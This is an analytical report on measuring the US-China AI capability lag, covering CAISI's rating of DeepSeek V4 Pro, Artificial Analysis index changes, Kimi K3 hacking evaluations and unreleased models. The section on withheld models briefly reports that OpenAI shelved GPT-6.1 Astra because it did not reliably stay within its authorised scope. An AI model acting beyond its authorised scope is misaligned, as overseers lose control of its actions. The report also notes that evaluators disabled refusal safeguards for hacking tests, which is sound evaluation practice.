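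Average scores understate the 12.5-fold difference in odds because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. On the cyber test, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks and V4 Pro 32%, and the odds calculated from those averages differ by a factor of only about five. Suppose V4 Pro solves 90% of the tasks in the easy half of a test and 10% in the hard half, for an average of 50%. A model with 12.5 times the odds would solve 99% of the easy half and 58% of the hard half, for an average of 79%. These averages are close to the actual scores on ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%.

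### From ratings to months

CAISI then plotted the models' ratings against their release dates and fitted one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance is the lag in months. The chart draws on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. The method can rate a model from whichever tasks it attempted. For example, GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, has a rating of 749 although CAISI's table has no ARC-AGI-2 score for it.

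Sampling error in the tests can't explain the difference between two months and eight. CAISI gives V4 Pro's rating a margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 rates about 800, as CAISI's comparison with V4 Pro implies, the best American rating rose about 460 points in the eight months to GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that pace, 28 points is about half a month of progress.

The rise was uneven, however. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5 and rated only about 200 points higher. The other 260 points came in the last two months. A gap of 460 points would equal about 14 months at the earlier pace and three and a half at the later one. Neither figure is a better estimate of V4 Pro's lag than eight months, but the spread illustrates Gan's point that a gap in capability doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months.

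### Where the gap arises

CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and the tests within each field equally, so a test that is alone in its field counts three times as much as each of the three mathematics competitions. The table shows three of the models' scores, each test's weight, and how much each test adds to the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in a weighted average of the raw scores.

| Test | Field | Weight | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Points added to the gap |
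|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% | 7.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% | 0.7 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% | 3.4 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% | 0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% | 0.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% | 6.6 |
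| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 97% | 92% | 100% | 0.2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0.0 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 94% | 99% | 0.2 |

V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics competitions and nearly matched GPT-5.5. The cyber test, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench carry half the weight but account for 17.8 of the 20 points by which V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5. The two held-out tests alone account for half of the gap.

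Without the held-out tests, and with the four remaining fields still weighted equally, V4 Pro's deficit falls from 20 points to about 13 against GPT-5.5 and from about 8 to 4 against Opus 4.6. If we also drop the cyber test, V4 Pro is less than one point behind Opus 4.6, which came out about two months earlier. So CAISI's own scores in science, mathematics and bug-fixing support much the same conclusion as the tests that DeepSeek chose.

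These averages are only a rough check. They don't adjust for task difficulty, and nobody can convert them into months without refitting CAISI's model. A poor result also isn't a reason to discard a test. But the averages show that the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes mostly from what a handful of tests measure and how much weight each one gets.

The cyber score warrants particular caution because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and used the item response model to estimate its score on the full set. That estimate contributes more to the gap than any other figure in the table.

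### The choice of tests

An evaluator who runs many tests and reports only the unfavourable results can make almost any model look weak. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select any of them for their results. If so, that rules out selection after the fact, but the choice of fields could still have been biased, because CAISI already had a good idea of where Chinese models were weak.

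Two earlier evaluations by CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, had found that the gap between American and Chinese models varied by task. In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December CAISI reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, against GPT-5's 89.8%, and slightly beat GPT-5 in one mathematics competition. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%.

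Neither evaluation gave a lag in months, so they can't show whether CAISI's estimate of the gap had grown. But the weakness in cyber tasks also appeared on different tests and in another company's model, so CAISI's choice of test for V4 Pro probably didn't create it. The Kimi report did not cover abstract reasoning, however. Without that field, V4 Pro's deficit to GPT-5.5 would be about 17 points instead of 20.

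The Kimi report can also be used to check the claim that V4 Pro is about as capable as GPT-5. Four of its benchmarks reappear in the V4 Pro evaluation, and V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on all of them: 74% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA-Diamond, 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME-2025 and 96% against 92% on SMT 2025. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two evaluations, which would make the comparison less reliable. If it did not, GPT-5 must have made up the difference on other tests, most likely in the fields where V4 Pro is weak.

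The weights are also open to argument. If each of the nine tests counted equally, V4 Pro would be about 14 points behind GPT-5.5. Weighting each field equally is easier to defend, since otherwise anyone could shrink the gap by adding more mathematics competitions. But whether hacking matters as much as science depends on what the parties want to limit, not on a statistical rule. For an agreement about cyberattacks, the relevant scores are 32% and 71%, and the mathematics results hardly matter.

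A single rating also describes an uneven model poorly. The item response model assumes that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage in odds everywhere, but GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro tied on PUMaC 2024. The eight-month lag is an average across fields, and V4 Pro may be nearly level in some and much further behind in others.

### Secret questions and different software

CAISI had good reason to use held-out tests. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks, so a model can score well by remembering answers. V4 Pro's strong results on public tests and weak results on held-out tests could mean that this happened, or that V4 Pro is worse at abstract puzzles and long programming tasks. The cyber result slightly favours the second explanation, because CAISI took those challenges from an existing training platform and V4 Pro still did badly.

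DeepSeek and CAISI can find different gaps even when they use the same test. On GPQA-Diamond, where a model only has to answer questions, their scores are almost identical: 90.1% and 90% for V4 Pro, and 91.3% and 91% for Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 0.2 points in DeepSeek's results and by five points in CAISI's. This test requires additional software that lets the model run commands and edit files over many steps. DeepSeek used its own framework, which allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI used a standard agent program with a fixed limit on text, and it says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

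The agreement on GPQA-Diamond, which CAISI used to rule out faults in its set-up, is good evidence that it had installed V4 Pro correctly. It is weaker evidence about the programming and cyber tests, where V4 Pro might have done better with software closer to what DeepSeek had used. CAISI defends its method by saying it gave every model the same software and budget. That is fair in one sense, but a common set-up may still favour one model if developers tune their models to different tools.

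### Why 2.7% does not contradict eight months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. This does not rule out a lag of eight months, because a percentage difference between scores is a poor guide to time. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored about 1% below Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 27% below it on ARC-AGI-2.

Percentages are even less informative for ratings, because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. V4 Pro's rating of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every rating, the difference would shrink to 20%, but each model's odds of solving any task would stay the same.

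The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised a different objection, contrasting the widening gap it saw in CAISI's chart with the roughly constant one in an index by the private firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI, however, described the lead in terms of time, writing that the American frontier tends to be ahead by roughly eight months. The lag in months can stay constant while the gap in points widens if both countries' models are improving faster than before. CAISI and Artificial Analysis also use different tests, so their rankings continued to differ later in 2026.

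### An evaluator that belongs to one side

The Decoder also wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda." The suspicion has some basis, since CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. The technical results of its September 2025 evaluation supported the claim that DeepSeek lagged, but the government presented them as a victory. When the evaluation was published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

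Not all American officials gain from a large gap, though. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American businesses were adopting them. A committee that wants Congress to act against Chinese models has reason to stress how good they are, while a department seeking credit for American success has reason to emphasise the gap. McGuire, who favours export controls, used the seven-month estimate as evidence that the controls were working.

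CAISI's position became weaker after the evaluation. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The White House had already forced out CAISI's director in April, days after he started. The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute still appeared in July. By November the centre had a new name and no permanent head, and Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the news agency that the centre's findings could now be altered or muted.

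This affects how much weight another government would give CAISI's next estimate, though it doesn't show that anyone altered the V4 Pro results. Under the bargaining theory, China learns nothing from a number that the American government would publish whether or not it was true. The direction of the disagreement over V4 Pro also makes a deal harder, because the American evaluator estimated a larger American lead than the Chinese company did.

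### What a Chinese negotiator could check

DeepSeek had the model, so it could rerun V4 Pro on every public test in CAISI's set. It could also test American models through their developers' paid services, though with limits. For its technical report, DeepSeek ran Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests with long documents but left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of its queries. CAISI has better access to American models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, the Commerce Department announced on 5 May that the three companies would give the government new models to test before release, then removed the details from its website. A Chinese negotiator would therefore know that CAISI could see unreleased models as well as the released ones it had compared.

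Anyone can repeat the arithmetic above on the published scores. Recalculating the ratings would require each model's result on each task, but CAISI's report gives only averages for the tests. A negotiator could therefore check the formula but not confirm that it produces a rating of 800 for V4 Pro.

The held-out tests would be the hardest part for a Chinese negotiator to accept, because the negotiator couldn't check whether PortBench's tasks were fair, whether its scoring program had errors, or whether an American developer had seen similar tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is somewhat easier to trust because a private foundation owns it, and DeepSeek could ask the foundation to repeat the test. CAISI could release PortBench's questions after the evaluation so that DeepSeek could rerun the test and look for mistakes. But developers could then train future models on the questions, so CAISI would need a new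 secret test for the next estimate.

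## Kimi K3 and the rankings of 2026: the gap depends on the tests

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within about a week several organisations had tested it. Because they all tested the same model, their disagreements are easier to interpret than those over the American lead in general. On one index, K3 was about five weeks behind the best American model. On a test of hacking skill, it never reached the final stage, which the leading American models reached about half the time. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro that autumn, and a change in the index's tests quadrupled the new model's measured distance from the leader.

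### Third overall and far behind at hacking

Artificial Analysis combines benchmarks in office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked K3 third with 57 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. No American model had scored above 56 until Fable 5 took first place on 9 June. K3 passed that mark after a lag of 37 days.

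Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly wrote that the accepted lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks," according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Moonshot's own results were a little more modest. It published scores on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 counted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* concluded that the figures put K3 among the strongest models but did not show that it had passed the American leaders. DeepSeek had also published results that placed its model behind those leaders, so neither company's figures support the claim that China had caught up.

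A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. Their main test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It has to crash the program, read and write its memory, take control of it, and then run whatever code the attacker wants.

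K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 reached the final stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference, because a model with a true success rate above about 7% would fail all 41 attempts less than one time in twenty.

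The institutes also ran K3 on a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models managed six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since a model with a true success rate of one third would have about a 10% chance of completing the attack at most once. The average number of steps is better evidence of the gap.

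UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a few tests, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so that score has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the attacker for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a route to the target.

The institutes also switched off the safeguards that normally make the American models refuse such requests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore measures what each side's models can do, which a government would want to know about a rival. It overstates the difference for an ordinary customer, who can use K3 for hacking but would often get a refusal from the American models.

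In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the private security firm Irregular found that K3 was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2 but had no verified success on the firm's harder set of challenges.

### From 3 points to 12

Artificial Analysis changed its index several times in 2026, and each of the changes below widened the gap between a Kimi model and an American one. The table compares the same two models before and after each change.

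| Models compared | Before | After | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 60 and 54 (April) | 55 and 43 (June, version 4.1) | 6, then 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 60 and 57 (July, version 4.1) | 50 and 44 (September, version 4.3) | 3, then 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58 and 55 (version 4.3) | 58 and 46 (October, version 5) | 3, then 12 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and K3's later score from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*. K3.1 Pro's 55 points on version 4.3 appear in kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a Belarusian news report that predicted the model would cut the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from 12 points to 3. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 on 27 October, it wrote that the gap "widens from 3 points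 to 12." The new tests returned the gap to its size before K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had spent months training.

The usual explanation is that version 5 relies more on private benchmarks, whose questions or answers are withheld from the public. Private tests made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on a Chinese technology site, agrees and says the change removed gains that developers had made by optimising for public questions.

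The scores on individual tests only partly fit this explanation. ITHome names two tests on which K3.1 Pro trails most, and both are public. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions, K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The test has a weight of 10%, so it adds 3.1 points to the 12-point gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where a model does research tasks by typing commands, K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. With a weight of 15%, that test accounts for 4.4 of the 11 points by which Astra leads K3.1 Pro.

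Kimi models have also done well on private tests. In July K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierCode 2.0, a new test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, K3.1 Pro scored 25.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat both with 28%. If Chinese models owed their scores mainly to memorised answers, they should have done much worse than Google's model on a test that nobody had seen.

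The gap widened partly because, in version 5, Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA, a public test of office tasks on which K3.1 Pro was nearly level with the leader. The test uses Elo ratings, a chess system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. K3.1 Pro had 1846 and Opus 5.5 had 1866, so a judge comparing their work would prefer Opus 5.5 about 53% of the time.

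The gap also depends on how hard the tests are. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond in September because the best models were already scoring close to the maximum. As V4 Pro's scores suggest, replacing easy tests with hard ones will usually widen the gap in points, even if every question is public. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed a 12-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 on an index that was still 80% public, so secret questions can't have been the main reason for that gap.

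The best evidence that Moonshot trained for particular tests comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which both require a model to work by typing commands. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which joined the index in September, K3 scored 13% and K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the best result of any model. K3.1 Pro scored only half that on Terminal-Bench-Science, which was new to the index. Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro on tasks like those in the older test, or the model may be weaker at science. Its low score on HLE-Diamond slightly favours the second explanation, because that test's questions come from a benchmark developers had long known.

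The 12-point gap also depends on how much work the testers let each model do. Opus 5.5 has several effort settings, which control how long it works on a task. Its score rises by 23 points from the lowest setting to the highest, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. The published comparison uses the highest setting. At the lowest, Opus 5.5 would score about 35, well below K3.1 Pro. A treaty that used such an index as a baseline would have to specify the budget per task as well as the tests.

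### Lags in months, and what they compare

The estimates of 2026 range from a few weeks to about eight months, and much of the variation comes from what each one compares.

| Estimate by | Date in 2026 | What was compared | Evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April | V4 Pro with the best American models | DeepSeek's choice of reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May | V4 Pro with the American frontier | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
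| Epoch AI | 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | Overall capability | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Fedasiuk | July | K3 with the American frontier | His reading of K3's results | "A matter of weeks" |
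| Calculation above | July | K3 with the American frontier | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | About 5 weeks |

Lags are longer in hacking than in general capabilities, which agrees with the joint assessment of K3. But Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, reported in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that Britain's AISI had found open-weight models closed part of the hacking gap during the year. AISI had chosen GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro as the open-weight models most likely to lead, and it planned to run the same tests on K3 once Moonshot published the weights.

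Epoch AI and the British institute compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. They diverge whenever a Chinese company keeps a strong model to itself, even briefly.

That happened when version 5 of the index came out. K3.1 Pro was on sale, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The leader was 12 points ahead of K3.1 Pro and 26 points ahead of the best models with downloadable weights, which scored 32. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Moonshot released the weights about a week later. If the published version performs as well as the one on sale, the gap between open and closed models shrank by 14 points in that week, although neither country's models had improved.

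The United States was behind in open-weight models. In mid-October the best American one, from Nvidia, scored 26 on the index, compared with 44 for K3. An American official could cite this comparison to argue that the country was losing, or cite the comparison of Opus 5.5 with K3.1 Pro to argue that it was comfortably ahead.

Which comparison matters depends on the agreement. To limit the models that terrorists or criminals could download, negotiators need to know the gap between open and closed models. If the aim is to limit what the two governments could do to each other, they need to compare each country's best model, whether or not anyone can download it.

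### What a score shows if the model learned from a rival

The Decoder suggested that K3's uneven results might be due to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This is plausible because the commercially available American models have safeguards against hacking requests. Training on their answers could therefore improve a model's office work and programming much more than its ability to attack software.

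K3 may simply have been weak at hacking because Moonshot had not trained it much for that purpose. According to kv.by, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test, which is based on newly discovered flaws in widely used software, and K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. Moonshot attributed the new model's skill to security material in its training data and to practice on security tasks. Outsiders can't check Moonshot's figures, but if they are roughly right, the large gap that UK AISI and CAISI measured in July was a poor guide to where Moonshot would be by the autumn.

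Neither explanation changes what K3 could do in July. A model that learned to write software from an American model's answers can write software, and countries setting rules for how they may use their models would have no reason to treat it differently from one that learned another way.

The source of the skill matters more for a pause. Suppose a follower is $L$ months behind at its present speed and owes a fraction $s$ of that speed to the leader's work. If its own research continues at a steady pace, Gan's equation implies that the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

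$$T = \frac{L}{s}\ln\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

A follower that is six months behind and copies nothing catches up in six months. If half its speed comes from copying, it needs 8.3 months. In Gan's example, where 81% of its speed comes from copying, it needs about 12 months. All three followers would have the same test scores today.

An accusation of distillation is therefore also a claim about how long the American lead will last. An American negotiator who thinks $s$ is high will expect the lead to last and ask for more, while a Chinese negotiator who thinks it is low will expect to catch up soon and concede less. Both sides are then optimistic in Fearon's sense, and their disagreement can rule out a deal.

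More benchmarks would not settle the question, because a score doesn't show where a model learned its skill. Better evidence would be the Chinese company's training data or the American companies' records of who bought large numbers of answers. Each side would have to trust the other's evidence or ask to inspect it.

### Tests that the losing side cannot check

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro used both public and private tests, and each side can keep its existing view by rejecting one kind, perhaps sincerely. The American side can dismiss a good Chinese score on a public test as the result of practice, and the Chinese side can dismiss a bad score on a private test as the result of bias in the test.

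Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, its scoring rules and many of its instructions to the models, so critics can examine its method more fully than those of most private evaluations. A Chinese negotiator could still object that the index consists mainly of tests in English. They could also object to the grading of AA-Briefcase, which carries 15% of the weight, because the judges are AI models that all come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses three judges for each kind of grading to reduce bias towards any one family of models. This helps protect Google's models if one judge favours Anthropic's style, but it wouldn't remove a preference that all the American models share.

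K3's second place on AA-Briefcase suggests that any such preference was small, at least in July. But a negotiator whose country had just lost nine points would probably want to see the graded work, and Artificial Analysis could not publish much of it without revealing the test.

Testing a model can also expose private questions to its developer. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, testers have to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that K3 was available at launch only through Moonshot's service. The same applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models never leave their control. Testers can avoid the problem with open-weight models by running them on their own machines.

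One compromise is to publish the questions and keep the answers secret. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt, a set of physics research problems, before it moved to a private subset in version 5. Developers could judge whether the questions were reasonable, while the CritPt team's server did the marking. But a company can pay physicists to solve the published problems and then train on their solutions, so the arrangement works only while the answers are expensive to find.

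### A test set held by both sides

The United States and China could instead build a test together. The British and American institutes showed that two states can run an assessment together and agree on the results, although as allies they had little reason to suspect each other. But if the United States and China each wrote half of the tasks, each could pass its half to its own developers before the test.

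Splitting the test would still make cheating visible. Let $g$ be the true American lead in rating points, $a$ the unfair advantage that the American model has on American tasks, and $c$ the advantage that the Chinese model has on Chinese tasks. The measured lead is then

$$g + a \ \text{ on the American half,} \qquad g - c \ \text{ on the Chinese half.}$$

Suppose the American model leads by 120 points on the American tasks and by 40 on the Chinese ones. The two models' advantages on their own countries' tasks add up to 80 points, and if neither advantage is negative, the true lead is between 40 and 120. The governments might disagree about where in that range it falls, but neither could reasonably claim that China was ahead or that the lead was 200.

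A model from a third country, such as one from France's Mistral, could narrow the range. If the American model beats it by 100 points on the American tasks and by 50 on the Chinese ones, the American advantage $a$ is 50. The true lead is then 70 points, and the Chinese advantage $c$ is 30. This works only if the third model has no advantage of its own on either half. If its developer had trained it on American answers, for example, it might share some of the American model's advantage, which would make the estimate of $a$ too low.

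Each side would also need to know that the other had not rewritten its half after seeing the results. Both could publish a cryptographic hash of their tasks before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. After the test, they would exchange the tasks, check that the codes matched and look for unfair questions. They would then need new tasks for the next round.

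A joint test would be hardest to arrange for hacking, where the gap is widest and a limit may be most urgent. UK AISI and CAISI could measure the American models' full ability only because they had versions without safeguards. Washington would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials use those versions, even briefly. A neutral laboratory could run the test for both sides, but it would then hold some of the most capable hacking tools in the world.

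The parties would also have to choose the subjects before anyone wrote a task. If American officials filled their half with hacking and Chinese officials filled theirs with mathematics, the two halves would give different gaps even if neither side cheated, because Chinese models were closer to American ones in mathematics. In the calculation above, that difference would look like bias. Each government would also know from existing scores which subjects and weights suited it.

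Even a fair test can measure only the models that the two sides submit. Moonshot published the weights of a version of K3.1 Pro after removing security material from its training. On the company's own hacking test, that version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version that kept the material. Anyone who tested only the published weights would have underestimated what the company could do.

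## Models that exist but have not been released

CAISI's chart of 1 May 2026 compares the "most capable publicly released" American and Chinese models, according to its caption, and GPT-5.5 is the strongest American model in the accompanying table. The comparison left out Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not made it generally available. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, had already evaluated Mythos Preview in March, and Britain's AI Security Institute had done so in April.

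Including Mythos Preview would probably have changed the eight-month estimate very little. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, and a newer American model doesn't change when GPT-5 came out. But because the chart leaves out Mythos Preview, it may well understate how much American models had improved since then. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were already about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. If Mythos Preview had rated 100 points higher than GPT-5.5, its odds would have been about 22 times V4 Pro's.

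In a later report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI captioned a similar chart as a comparison of the "most capable U.S. and PRC models", without the words "publicly released". It may have added models that only it could test, or simply shortened the caption. A foreign government would need to know which before using the chart in a negotiation.

### Models that companies kept back

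In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. The Next Web reported that in October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. By 18 November OpenAI was listing GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If GPT-6.1 never goes on sale, charts of public models will omit it, even though OpenAI had a working version in September.

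A government can also delay a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, says that the company was starting the release with a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR identified four models that the company had never released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* One dates from 2022. Anthropic finished training the other three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026.

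The table gives the shortest time for which each developer can have held its model, counting from the latest date that fits these reports.

| Model | Developer | Existed by | Status | Shortest possible hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | March | Not generally available on 1 May | 1 month |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 26 June | Full system card on 9 July | 13 days |
| Model 2 | Anthropic | July | Unreleased on 5 November | 3 months |
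| Model 3 | Anthropic | August or September | Unreleased on 5 November | 5 weeks |
| Model 4 | Anthropic | September or October | Unreleased on 5 November | 5 days |

Holding a model back for a long time matters to the lead only if it is better than the models on sale, as Model 4 was. It scored 178.6 on Anthropic's own capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two of the company's public models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, scored 174.5 and 172.5. Model 4 was about twice as far ahead of Opus 5.5 as Opus 5.5 was ahead of Mythos 5.1. A Chinese technology report, 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), published these scores two days after METR's assessment, so Chinese officials could easily have seen them.

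Chinese companies also withhold models, as Moonshot did with the version of K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking. But this doesn't show how long Moonshot had K3.1 Pro before putting it on sale. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro doesn't say when that model finished training. Public releases also can't show whether either DeepSeek or Moonshot has a stronger model that it hasn't released.

### Correcting the lag for holding times

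Suppose the leader finishes a model of a certain ability at time $t_L$ and releases it $h_L$ months later. The follower finishes an equally capable model at time $t_F$ and releases it after $h_F$ months. Someone who sees only the releases measures a lag of $(t_F + h_F) - (t_L + h_L)$, while the true lag is $t_F - t_L$. So

$$\text{true lag} = \text{measured lag} + h_L - h_F.$$

If the leader holds its model for three months before release and the follower holds its model for one, CAISI's eight-month lag becomes a true lag of 10 months. If the leader holds its model for one month and the follower for four, the true lag is five months. Equal holding times don't change the lag, however long they are.

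Each government probably knows more about its own companies' delays than about its rival's. Suppose American companies hold their models for three months and Chinese companies for four, and each government allows for its own side's delay but assumes that the other side releases its models immediately. The American government calculates an American lead of 11 months, and the Chinese government calculates one of four months, while the true lead is seven. Their estimates are seven months apart even though both governments accept CAISI's measurement. Each thinks it is stronger than its rival believes, and that kind of disagreement can rule out a deal.

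The formula uses the holding time of the model that the follower has just matched. For V4 Pro, that model is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. If American companies have since begun to hold their models for longer, the change will not affect the corrected lag until Chinese models match the models that are now unreleased. In that case, a government that kept using the old holding time would underestimate the present lead.

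Negotiators would also have to agree on when a model begins to exist. The dates for Models 2, 3 and 4 mark the end of training, but a developer can use a partly trained version earlier. It can also keep improving a model after the main training run, so the released version may be better than the one it had at the start of the holding period.

### Using an unreleased model for research

A developer that keeps its best model in-house can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. If this works well, the developer's lead grows while the model remains unreleased.

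Using data that includes unreleased models, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and quotes METR's report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

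If a leader works at $m$ times its former pace for $h$ months, it gains an extra $(m-1)h$ months of progress, measured at the old pace. At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month hold adds 2.7 months, of which AI would account for about 2.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, so a three-month hold could add between 0.3 and 5.7 months. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which would reduce the extra progress to 1.2 months.

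Even these figures overstate the effect on the lead, because a follower can also use AI for research, including the American models on sale. The leader gains only to the extent that AI helps its research more than the follower's. That may happen even when both sides have the same model, because a company can run many more copies than most customers can afford. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their own models as the public uses, though this is a rough guess.

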